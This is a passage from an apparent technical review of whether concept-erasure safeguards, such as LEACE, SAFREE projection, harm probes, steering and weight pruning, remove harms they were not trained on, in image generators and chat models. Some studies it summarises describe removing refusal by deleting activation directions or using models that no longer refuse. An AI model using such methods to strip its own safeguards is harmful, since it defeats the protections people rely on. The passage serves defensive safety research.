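If we add an eighth, unlabelled harm that resembles the first three and centres on (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), the seven deleted directions cover 75% of that vector's squared length. But the eighth number still centres on 0.5 for this harm and on 0 for everything else, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.25 on that number misclassifies only 0.6% of cases. In practice, the harmless class would probably contain some examples of the eighth harm. If they make up 1% of that class, the deleted directions tilt very slightly and the harm remains about as easy to detect.

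LEACE changes as little as possible, which is a disadvantage for the developers here because the eighth harm has no label and so counts as information to preserve. A cruder method that deleted more dimensions might remove some of that harm by accident, along with harmless content.

The guarantee also depends on the data used for fitting. Suppose the developers fitted LEACE to ordinary captions, and that in song lyrics the first harm, violence, also has a mean of 0.5 in the eighth number. Violent lyrics would then be as readable after erasure as the eighth harm, because the means in lyrics differ from those in captions. This would happen even though the seven labels are correct and complete for the captions.

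Methods like SAFREE, which remove the span of a list of terms, don't have this guarantee even for the listed harms. The theorem concerns differences between the means of labelled examples, and the vectors of terms like "Pornography" may not span those differences. To get the guarantee, developers would have to collect representative examples of each listed harm, along with harmless examples.

### Keeping a second label

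A concept often overlaps with something that the developers want to keep, as violence does with surgery. LEACE takes no account of this, because it minimises the total change to the vectors, whatever that change affects. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to protect one chosen label. If Σ_XY is the covariance matrix of the representations with the label to be kept, their method, SPLICE, requires

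PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

The erased concept is still linearly guarded, and the covariance with the other label does not change. This is possible only if the two labels' subspaces share no direction after whitening. If medical prompts and violent prompts differed from the rest along exactly the same direction, no matrix could erase one concept and keep the other.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on the last layer of several Llama models, using unfinished sentences about professions. They wanted the choice between "he" and "she" to depend on facts (a waitress is a woman) but not on stereotypes (plumbers are men). They measured each influence as the factor by which the odds of "he" are multiplied when a profession's score rises by one unit, so a factor of 1 means no influence. In Llama 2 7B, the factor for stereotypes fell from 3.59 to 0.85 with LEACE and to 0.79 with SPLICE. The factor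 for facts fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE, so SPLICE amplified the influence of facts instead of preserving it. In Llama 3 8B, the factor for facts fell less with SPLICE (from 19.0 to 13.4) than with LEACE (to 7.7).

SPLICE has to change the vectors more to meet the second condition. Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should beat LEACE. They also prove that its advantage disappears if someone refits a linear classifier after erasure without penalising large weights. Two projections that delete the same directions lose the same linear information, and the refitted weights compensate for any difference in where the projected points land. SPLICE therefore mainly helps when nobody retrains the model after erasure, which is the usual case for safeguards on large models. Someone also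 has to name what to protect, and a label for surgery would not protect information about boxing.

### Classifiers that are not linear

Two classes can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the harmless prompts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmful ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the same number of prompts at each point. Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every harmless prompt and −1 for every harmful one, and a network with one hidden layer can learn this rule.

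Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase such patterns with kernels. A kernel measures how similar two vectors are by, in effect, computing many new features from each vector, such as the products of pairs of its numbers, and taking the dot product of the two sets of features. Erasing a direction in the feature space can remove a curved pattern from the original space. Since a model needs ordinary vectors as input, they also trained a small network to change the original vectors so that their features match the erased ones.

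They tested the method on gender in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Before erasure, every classifier they tried identified a word's gender association more than 99% of the time. The table gives the accuracy after erasure with three of the kernels they used. Chance is about 50%.

| Classifier used after erasure | Linear erasure | Polynomial kernel | RBF (Gaussian) kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
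| Same kernel and settings as the erasure | 54% | 59% | 69% |
| Linear | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| Polynomial, fixed test settings | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| RBF, fixed test settings | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Kernel erasure gave some protection against a classifier with the same kernel and settings. It was no better than linear erasure against the other classifiers, and polynomial erasure could fail even against a polynomial classifier if the settings were different. Ravfogel and colleagues had hoped to find one feature space that contained everything about gender, but they found no sign of one.

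However, whether erasure worked depends on the measure. Another test compares how strongly male and female first names associate with words for science and the arts. Linear erasure reduced this association from 1.56 to about 0.74, about as much as any of the kernels did. It therefore removed much of this crude association, even though a small network could still recover gender almost perfectly.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that nobody can make a concept undetectable to every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the data could still contain the information in an encrypted form that no practical classifier could read.

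### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection to give the vectors of each class nearly the same distribution, rather than to defeat a particular classifier. It measures the remaining difference with maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the classes' average features under a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. Running a version of LEACE first to equalise the means usually gave the best results.

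The method erased far more gender information than the kernels had. On GloVe, a network's accuracy at identifying gender fell from 100% to 51.8%, where chance is 50%. On the biography data, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, where always guessing the same gender gets 53.5%. Neither result proves that so little gender information remains, since a stronger classifier or more data might recover more.

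But the method also removed much of the information about profession. To get the biography result, Saillenfest and Lemberger kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, gender and profession accuracy both fell to 54.1%. LEACE, which deletes a single dimension for a two-valued label, lowered profession accuracy by about two percentage points in a similar test by Belrose and colleagues. Most of the loss therefore comes from trying to remove nonlinear information. Profession and gender are also correlated in these biographies, so any method that truly removes gender will lose some profession accuracy.

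### The limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds how much information a representation can keep after a concept A is perfectly erased. Perfect erasure means that the erased representation carries zero bits of information about A, so no classifier, however powerful, can predict A better than a constant guess. The erased representation can then carry at most H(X | A) bits about the original representation X, where H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known.

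An eraser can reach this limit when, for example, there are four equally likely vectors, with x₁ and x₂ in one class and x₃ and x₄ in the other. Identifying a vector takes two bits, one of which is its class. An eraser that maps x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another hides the class completely and keeps the other bit.

The result assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and classes, that there are more representations than classes, and that no representation occurs in two classes. The paper's eraser reaches the limit when the classes also have the same set of probabilities, possibly in a different order. If one class has two equally likely vectors and the other has one common and one rare vector, perfect erasure is still possible but has to lose more information. Developers would also need to know these probabilities. In tests on GloVe and OpenAI embeddings,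 the researchers had to estimate them from samples, which weakens the guarantee. Their erasers leaked less about the concept than the other methods did, but retained only about as much information as other nonlinear methods.

Perfectly erasing a concept with eight equally common classes loses only three bits of information, but a model may not be able to use the rest. When all the vectors are equally likely, the eraser may pair them across classes in any way, so "nurse" might end up with the same output as "plumber" or "boxer". A classifier trained afterwards could learn to work with these outputs, but an existing image generator would probably draw the wrong thing.

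Perfect erasure also doesn't help with a harm that has no label. An eraser that reaches the limit maps each vector within a class to a different output. If examples of the eighth harm are in the harmless class, anyone who knows that a prompt is labeled harmless can recover the original vector from the output and detect the harm in it.

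## How far does a list reach harms it does not name in image generators?

Safeguards like SAFREE delete one fixed subspace from every prompt, which helps with unlisted harms only if harms of different kinds share directions. The eighth harm in the LEACE example was made up, and so was the 75% of its squared length that the listed directions covered. Park and colleagues studied how much real harms overlap in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using their list of 30 terms for each of seven categories. ("Kidnapping" appears under both illegal activity and violence, so the 210 entries contain 209 different terms.)

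### Do different harms share directions?

For each category, Park and colleagues embedded the terms, subtracted the mean and kept the k directions that account for most of the remaining variation. If the columns of U and V are the directions of two such subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖²/k

where the double bars now mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In other words, the overlap is how much of one subspace's directions the other subspace covers, on average. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random subspaces the average is k/d, the same baseline as for coverage.

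The first test measured how much a category's subspace depends on the choice of terms. The researchers drew two samples of terms from the same category and compared the resulting subspaces, repeating this 100 times per category. The overlap was 0.342 for samples of 5 terms, 0.563 for samples of 10 and 0.646 for samples of 20. Random subspaces of these sizes would overlap by less than 0.03, so even short lists for the same harm produce subspaces that overlap far more than random ones. But if two developers each wrote five terms for violence, their safeguards would delete quite different subspaces.

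Harmless categories had similar overlaps, at 0.372, 0.618 and 0.728. Park and colleagues call the two kinds of category indistinguishable, although the harmless ones scored somewhat higher at every sample size.

The paper describes the two samples as disjoint, but at the largest size, 20 terms each, that would take 40 terms, and each category has only 30. If both samples came from the same 30 terms, they shared at least 10, which alone would produce an overlap of about 0.5 if the test compared full spans. The figure of 0.646 is therefore weak evidence that 20 terms are enough to define a category. The smaller samples don't have this problem, and the comparison with harmless categories is still fair if harmful and harmless categories went through the same procedure.

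The second test compared different categories with each other. Harm categories overlapped by 0.028, averaged over subspaces of 4 to 12 dimensions. Unrelated harmless categories overlapped by 0.021, and groups of dog breeds by 0.076. The random baseline for 8 dimensions is 0.010. By this measure, harms such as hate and violence overlap barely more than unrelated harmless subjects do, and far less than dog breeds, although dog breeds are a demanding comparison because their names are unusually alike.

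However, subtracting the mean may hide what harms have in common. Suppose that the first coordinate of every harmless word is 0, that two hate terms lie at (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and that two violence terms lie at (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Both categories have the mean (1, 0, 0). After it is subtracted, the hate terms vary only in the second coordinate and the violence terms only in the third, so the overlap is 0. Yet the first coordinate alone separates all four original terms from harmless words. Park and colleagues apparently subtracted each category's own mean, so their test compares how terms vary within each category. It can't rule out that all the categories are shifted in the same direction from ordinary vocabulary.

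### The held-out transfer ratio

A more direct test is to leave a category off the list and see how much of it the rest of the list covers. For a held-out category c, Park and colleagues fit a k-dimensional subspace U₋c to the terms of the other six categories and compute the held-out transfer ratio,

HTRₖ(c) = Cov(c; U₋c) / Cov(−c; U₋c)

The ratio is the subspace's average coverage of the held-out category's terms divided by its average coverage of the terms in the six seen categories. If average coverage is 80% for the seen terms and 48% for the violence terms, the ratio for violence is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the subspace covers the held-out and seen categories equally well.

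The paper gives the ratios only as a plot. Its text says that held-out coverage is far below seen coverage, with differences between categories, and that raising k does not close the gap. This is the result that bears most directly on unlisted harms, and it agrees with the low overlap between categories.

But some of the gap would appear with any list. The denominator apparently uses the same terms that produced the subspace, and the k leading directions are by definition the ones that cover those terms best. With k = 180, seen coverage would reach 100% whatever the terms meant. The first test suggests that new terms from a *seen* category would also score lower than the fitted ones, so the ratio combines the drop from new words with the drop from a new kind of harm. Fitting the subspace to 20 terms from each of the six categories and using the other 10 from each for the denominator could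 separate the two.

The ratio also needs a comparison with harmless words. In the earlier idealised case, where words share only their mean, the span of 180 terms would cover all of the seen terms and about 50% of any other word, including harmless ones such as "picnic". A ratio of 0.5 would then show no transfer specific to harm. Absolute coverage matters too, because a ratio of about 1 can come from a random subspace, which covers seen and held-out terms equally badly.

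I would therefore take the direction of this result as well supported and its size as uncertain. 

### What a longer list costs harmless words

Developers can respond to poor coverage by adding terms to the list and deleting more directions. Enlarging the deleted subspace never lowers its coverage of any vector, harmful or harmless, so some trade-off between coverage and selectivity follows from the algebra. Measurements can show how steep that trade-off is. If harmful terms were concentrated in a few directions, a safeguard could delete those and leave nearly everything else intact.

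Park and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of the terms' total variation that lies along the j-th leading direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 2.6. A single harm category has an effective rank of about 22, and the pooled list has one of 187.47. The paper concludes that covering the pooled list means removing many directions.

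These numbers are less striking when compared with their upper limits. After the mean is subtracted, 30 terms can vary in at most 29 directions, and 209 different terms in at most 208. The pooled list reaches 90% of its limit, but a list of 209 foods, tools, animals and hobbies might do the same. The paper gives no effective rank for a harmless list of equal length. Unrelated harmless categories overlapped slightly less than the harmful ones, so a harmless list could well score higher. The result shows that a varied list needs many directions, but not whether harm is more scattered than other subjects.

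The two figures are also inconsistent. The effective rank of a pooled set can't exceed the sum of the effective ranks of its parts. Variation within the seven categories contributes at most 7 × 22 = 154, and the differences between the category means add at most six, so the total can't exceed 160. Unsquared singular values (the lengths of the variation along each direction) would give a higher figure, but the paper's definition squares them.

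Subtracting the mean affects the effective rank even more. If the shared mean held half of the squared length and the other half had an effective rank of 187, the raw vectors would have an effective rank of only about 27. Projection acts on the raw vectors, but their lower rank doesn't make removal any easier, because the extra concentration comes from a mean that harmless words also have.

Despite these objections, deleting 187 of 768 directions still removes 24% of a random vector's squared length, and harmless words that resemble the listed terms will lose more.

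To find out which harmless words are most at risk, Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones, such as "river" and "sandwich". It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen in training and flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms. It also flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from subjects closer to unsafe content: combat sports, historical conflict, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery.

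The 27.0% rate depends on which terms count as safety-adjacent. The list includes "surgery" and "punch", but also "museum", "kitchen" and "medal", which hardly anyone would confuse with a harm. The rate may be higher for terms that are close to a harm. "Bleeding" and "skinning" are on both the unsafe and the allowed lists, so the classifier must get each of them wrong on one list. A language model suggested the unsafe terms, including "autopsy", "depression" and "intimacy", and nobody edited its choices. Park and colleagues say the main trends held with other word lists.

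Two explanations could reconcile the linear classifier's 94.5% with the finding that harms share so little. The classifier scores every term along a single direction, which could be a common shift away from harmless vocabulary that the overlap test would have missed. That direction could also be the sum of seven separate ones, as in the LEACE example, where adding the first seven numbers separates all seven listed harms from harmless prompts even though each harm has its own axis. Training the classifier on six categories and testing it on the seventh would help to tell these explanations apart.

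The last test measured the damage from projection itself. The researchers deleted a pooled unsafe subspace from the vectors of many words, rescaled them to length 1, and compared each word's vector before and after. The cosine similarity is √(1 − coverage), so a word with 36% coverage has a similarity of 0.8. Deleting a shared mean that held half the squared length would lower every word's similarity to 0.71 without changing how the words relate to one another.

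A second measure avoids this problem. It is the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that are still among the ten nearest after projection, with closer neighbours given more weight. If "surgery" had ten equally close neighbours and kept seven, it would score 0.7. On both measures, unsafe terms changed most, safety-adjacent terms came next and general harmless terms changed least. Deleting more directions damaged the safety-adjacent terms further and began to affect the general ones. The order was the same in T5 and in the larger CLIP encoder of SDXL, although T5 preserved less overall.

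The trade-off is real in these encoders, but the tests don't show how much coverage of safety-adjacent terms increases for a given gain in coverage of held-out harms. Measuring that would require plotting the two against each other at each rank. Park and colleagues conclude that no fixed subspace is adequate and propose correcting each prompt separately.

### From word vectors to pictures

All of these tests examine only the text encoder. They also use one pooled vector for each isolated term, while the generator uses the vectors of all the tokens in a full prompt. A harm's coverage therefore might not predict whether it appears in the picture.

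Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, instead measured the share of harmful pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced for sexual and for violent prompts. They used it with Safe Latent Diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues. At each denoising step, this method compares the generator's prediction for the user's prompt with its prediction for a text of harmful keywords, and steers the picture away from the keywords. The researchers varied the categories the keywords came from.

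| Categories on the list | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts | Harmful pictures, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Lists that didn't name the harm worked much better on violent prompts than on sexual ones. For violent prompts, keywords for illegal activity removed about two thirds of the harmful pictures, and even keywords for sexual content removed half. For sexual prompts, no unrelated category helped much. The hate keywords seem to have made things worse, with the rate of harmful pictures rising from 67.2% to 72.4%. But all the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 pictures per setting, and a rise of that size in so few pictures could be chance.

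It isn't clear why almost any list helps with violent prompts. Robbery and assault look alike in pictures, which may explain the effect of the illegal-activity keywords. Steering away from any unpleasant text may also make pictures milder in general. A list of harmless keywords would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The table also shows that a longer list can protect less well against a harm it names, which the geometric analysis leaves out. Extending the list from sexual content to all categories raised the rate for sexual prompts from 3.2% to 48.8%. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to how the method combines its keywords into one direction. In an idealised case, the average of seven unit vectors at right angles to each other has a component of only 1/7 along each of them. Opposite unit vectors cancel out completely. When the researchers broke down the combined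 direction for sexual prompts, the sexual component was weak, and the balance between categories changed from one denoising step to the next.

Projection shouldn't have this problem, because adding anchors to the span can't shrink the part of a given vector that projection removes. But Xiang and colleagues report similar conflicts for safeguards that work on the text encoder's output. Other steps, such as SAFREE's choice of which tokens to edit, may cause those conflicts.

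Park and colleagues found similar results on another set of prompts, ViSU. With keywords from all seven categories, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced nudity from 42.9% to 31.7%. This is a relative cut of 26%, close to the 27% cut in harmful pictures that Xiang and colleagues found for sexual prompts with the full list. SAFREE reduced nudity on ViSU much further, to 9.4%.

The order was reversed when results were averaged over all 20 harm categories in ViSU. The rate of unsafe pictures fell from 32.0% to 18.0% with Safe Latent Diffusion and to 20.5% with SAFREE. Both methods used the same seven categories and had some effect beyond nudity, but more than half of the unsafe pictures remained. The test used only 200 pictures per method, which is too few to rank the two. It also does not isolate unlisted harms, because some of the 20 categories, such as nudity, clearly fall under the seven.

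### Twenty-one concepts left out of training

A safeguard can also be trained on a list's entries to learn what harmful pictures look like. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested how well this carries over to concepts that are not on the list. Their method, PSA, adapts an image generator to the limits of individual users. Its dataset has 810 concepts in ten categories. PSA trains on seven of these categories, which match Park et al.'s except that propaganda replaces illegal activity.

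For each concept, a language model wrote a harmful prompt and a harmless rewrite of it, and an image generator drew both. A small network added to the generator's cross-attention layers then learned to favour the harmless picture when a user's profile bans the concept, and the harmful one when the profile allows it. The 1,000 user profiles were simulated.

Lei and colleagues tested PSA on 21 concepts that they had excluded from training, three in each of the seven categories, including "guillotine execution", "swastika graffiti" and "upskirt photography". They set PSA to its strictest profile, that of a five-year-old, which bans all seven categories. A model that takes both pictures and text judged whether each picture contained harmful content. The comparison method, SafetyDPO, trains on similar pairs of pictures but applies the same standard to every user.

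| Generator | Unsafe pictures, concepts seen in training | Unsafe pictures, 21 unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL without a safeguard | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| SDXL with SafetyDPO | 48.5% | 62.1% |
| SDXL with PSA | 12.4% | 35.2% |

PSA and SafetyDPO each kept roughly two thirds of their effect on unseen concepts. Relative to the unprotected generator, PSA removed 85% of unsafe pictures for seen concepts and 59% for unseen ones, while SafetyDPO removed 42% and 27%. PSA's rate of unsafe pictures rose more on unseen concepts, by 22.8 percentage points against SafetyDPO's 13.6, because PSA had removed more of them for seen concepts.

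This is much better transfer than the low overlap between harm categories would suggest, but the test is also easier because the 21 new concepts belong to categories the generator was already trained on. A generator that has learned to avoid other executions, for example, has already learned part of what it needs to avoid the guillotine. In the terms used earlier, the experiment tests incomplete entries more than missing ones. Holding out a whole category, as Park and colleagues did, would show whether training on violence and hate helps with self-harm.

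Training on examples also seems to matter more than naming the categories. Lei and colleagues used ESD and UCE, two methods that edit a generator's weights, to erase the seven category labels. On the I2P prompts, this barely changed the share of inappropriate pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which went from 38.0% to 35.6% with ESD and to 39.5% with UCE. PSA with the strictest profile reduced it to 11.9%. These methods differ in more than their lists, but a label like "violence" evidently doesn't cover the many things people consider violent.

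The test has only 21 concepts, so a single one can move the overall rate by almost five percentage points, and the results aren't broken down by category. One of the three concepts under "shocking" is harlequin ichthyosis, a severe genetic skin disease. A generator that doesn't depict it scores as safer, but a medical educator would consider that a failure of selectivity.

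## Is harmfulness in a language model a few directions or many?

Park, Lee and Shim studied 209 harmful terms in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The terms had an effective rank of 187, and different harms shared almost no directions once the researchers had subtracted the mean. Some studies of chat models seem to find the opposite, with dozens of harms lying along a single direction. If removing that direction also removed the harm, developers could list a few harms and also remove others they had never thought of.

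### One direction behind 55 probes

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta. They took 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, from an existing set of harmful questions. For each kind, they trained a linear probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations, to distinguish ten prompts of that kind from ten everyday instructions. Each probe's weights form a vector that points from harmless to harmful.

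The researchers then counted how many directions it takes to account for 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors. One direction was enough in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors are equally long, their typical cosine similarity with that direction is about 0.97. The result was similar for Qwen2 7B, a chat model from Alibaba, but at a lower percentage.

The common direction may not represent harm. All the harmless prompts came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from another, so every probe could also use differences in phrasing between the two. When Shah and colleagues scored words from other texts, the ten highest-scoring words for the weapon probe in layer 16 included "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". Nine of those ten were also in the top ten for data theft in layer 19. The probes were 90% accurate on test data from the original datasets,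 but the combined probes averaged 65% on harmful prompts and maths problems from two other datasets.

Ten prompts may also be too few to learn what is particular to one kind of harm, such as employment scams. Shah and colleagues checked whether the weight vectors for the 55 kinds of harm cluster by their 11 broader categories, and found that the match was no better than chance. So the small differences between the probes could be mostly noise, and probes trained on more data might well need more than one direction.

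### Deleting the direction and pushing along it

Shah and colleagues deleted directions from five layers of the model and had a second model judge the first model's answers to 100 harmful prompts. They measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| What they deleted | Safe answers, Llama 3.1 | MMLU, Llama 3.1 | Safe answers, Qwen2 | MMLU, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
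| Nothing | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| Main direction | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |
| All 55 directions | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |

Two more safe answers out of 100 could easily be chance. The utility scores are noisy too, since deleting the main direction is unlikely to have improved Llama's general knowledge by five points. Shah and colleagues argue that the similar results for one direction and for 55 support the low rank, but two interventions that both do almost nothing would also give similar results.

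The researchers also trained new probes after deleting each old probe's direction. Average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87% in Llama and stayed at 89% in Qwen2. The new probes were also linear, so they relied on linear information that remained after the deletion. The erasure method INLP needs many rounds of deletion for the same reason. The result therefore doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation.

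Steering had a much larger effect. It replaces an activation x with

x′ = ‖x‖ (x − αv)/‖x − αv‖

where v is the main direction and α sets the strength. Deletion sets the component along v to zero, while steering can push it far below zero and then restores the vector's original length. At the best setting, all 100 of Llama's answers were safe. Shah and colleagues describe the loss of MMLU accuracy as minor and give it only as a plot. In Qwen2, steering greatly reduced harmful answers without eliminating them. When they repeated the experiment on Llama's residual stream, the running sum that carries information from one layer to the next, steering gave no consistent improvement.

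A single direction can be enough to change a model's behaviour, even though deleting that direction removes very little. A safeguard that projects out a span of directions, as SAFREE does, has only the effect of deletion.

### Weights found with one harm and tested on another

Shah and colleagues used all 55 kinds of harm to find their direction, so their experiment doesn't show whether that direction would also apply to a kind of harm they had left out. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, left some kinds of harm out, but they removed individual weights (the numbers a model learns in training) instead of directions.

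They started with harmful requests and answers from a version of the model that no longer refused. For each weight W, they computed the score

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the penalty the model receives for giving the harmful answer a low probability. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful answer less likely, at least for small changes. They picked out the weights with the most negative scores, spared any that also mattered for everyday instructions, and set the rest to zero. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

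The researchers pruned models using one category of harm and tested them on another. The five categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. To prune with malware and test on privacy, for example, they kept only the malware requests that had nothing to do with privacy, which excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. They checked the selection by hand and removed malware requests from the privacy test in the same way. They ran the tests on models that could no longer refuse, so a drop in harmful answers could not come from extra refusals.

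Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights for any one harmful category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others, across almost all pairs, though they give the percentages only as a heat map. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. Pruning also reduced harmful answers in nearly all of their tests of deliberate attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. In Qwen2.5 14B, the weights for malware and for physical harm overlapped considerably, while the weights for a harmful category and for answering trivia questions hardly overlapped.

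This is the best evidence here that a short list can reach harms it doesn't name. But the weights may support something other than harm, such as the step-by-step style in which models answer these requests. Harmless how-to questions would be a stricter comparison than trivia, because trivia answers are usually very short. The pruned models also often produced repetitive nonsense when they could not refuse, which counts as a success for safety but doesn't show that they can answer the same prompt harmlessly.

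Most general abilities survived pruning. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused too many requests, including harmless questions about personal finance. When Orgad and colleagues tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, the model's ability to give harmful answers also fell. Pruning therefore doesn't separate every ability from the others the way it separated harmfulness.

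Safety training seems to create much of this separation. In models that had not yet had it, pruning away harmful answers reduced general ability more. Orgad and colleagues found that the separation grew gradually over the training stages of one model, OLMo 3 7B, especially once the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. CLIP's text encoder has not been trained to refuse requests, which may be one reason harms look more scattered there, though this is a guess.

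After pruning, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger once the researchers had stopped them from simply refusing. The weights that produce harmful answers are therefore largely separate from those used to recognise harm, and a result about one set doesn't apply to the other.

### Harm and refusal

A similar distinction appears in the activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token the user writes with those at the last formatting token, which the software adds afterwards. When the model accepts a harmful request, the activations at the user's last token resemble those for other harmful requests, but at the last formatting token they resemble those for other accepted requests.

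Zhao and colleagues added each of the two directions to the model's activations on harmless instructions and asked it whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction, measured at the last token of the user's instruction, tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction, measured at the last token of the whole prompt, tended to leave it at "No". They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. Experiments that track refusal may therefore find few directions because the model responds to many kinds of harm in the same way.

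Adding the harmfulness direction can also make a model refuse harmless instructions, so removing it from a chat model could remove part of what the model uses to decide whether to refuse. The effect also leaves some doubt about why steering worked for Shah and colleagues. The calculation that produces v doesn't determine its sign, so subtracting v could have pushed activations towards harm and made the model more cautious.

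### What remains of each category

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) removed what all harms share from each category's direction and measured what was left. (This is not the Park who studied text encoders with Lee and Shim.) They used the same taxonomy as Shah and colleagues, but worked with its 11 broad categories.

For each category they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. One pair asks how to use a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund and how to file one's own refund correctly. Because the two prompts share a topic and a form, this is a better comparison than questions from one dataset and instructions from another. Subtracting the mean activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones gives a category vector v_c. A mixed set of pairs from all categories gives a general harm vector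 v_g in the same way. The category residual is

ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

where v̂_g is v_g scaled to length one. This is the projection formula for a single anchor, so the residual is at right angles to general harm.

The researchers added each residual to the activations of harmless instructions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then asked each model whether the instruction could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The residuals fell into three groups.

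| Effect on judgements of harm | Categories |
|---|---|
| Large in all three models | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller but positive | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or near zero | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

The categories ranked in a very similar order across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. A second set of harmless prompts gave consistent results. One possible explanation is that sexual or hateful text is harmful in itself, while fraud and malware requests differ from harmless ones mostly in intent, which the general vector may already capture.

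The residuals' effects on refusal are less consistent, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen2.5, the residual for hate raised the share of instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%.

These results count against the idea that one shared direction contains everything harmful. However, Park, Jeong and colleagues chose the length of the vectors they added, so the experiment shows what a residual can do at a given strength but not how much of an ordinary harmful prompt lies along it. If the residuals are naturally short, general harm could still dominate. The general vector also came from all 11 categories, so the test doesn't show how well a vector built from ten of them would capture the eleventh.

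Adding a residual at one layer usually brought activations in later layers closer to the general harm direction, and did so more than adding random directions that were also at right angles to it. If a safeguard deletes the general direction at only one layer, later layers could therefore rebuild it from category-specific signals. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer because of this kind of problem.

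### A search that found no toxicity direction

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for concepts that occupy several directions. A concept cone is the set of all vectors formed by adding a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more. Every direction in the cone should affect the same behaviour. They mainly studied whether a model gives true answers to simple factual statements. In Qwen2.5 7B they found cones with one to five dimensions, and deleting directions sampled from any of them turned every true answer into a false one. So even when one direction completely controls a behaviour, other directions may control it too.

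Their attempt to do the same for toxicity failed. They used ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and harmless phrases about minority groups, and tried two ways of finding a single direction to start from. The first took the difference between the mean activations for toxic and harmless phrases. Deleting this direction stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still did not write toxic text. The second compared a model that produces toxic text with one that doesn't, and deleting the resulting direction made the output unintelligible. Because neither direction worked, they could not train a cone.

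Yu and colleagues' failure to find a useful cone for toxicity is weak evidence that toxicity takes many directions. They tested whether deleting a direction would make the model write toxic text, so they were looking for something that holds toxicity back, which is closer to refusal than to toxic content itself. They also failed to find a useful cone for sentiment, although earlier researchers had found a linear direction for it, so the search method may not work well for either concept.

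### What happens as more directions go

If harm occupied a fixed number of directions, removing that many should stop harmful answers, and removing more should mainly damage the model. Belo and colleagues varied the number of directions removed by their whitening method and by ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), an earlier method that also projects out harmful directions but doesn't whiten the vectors first.

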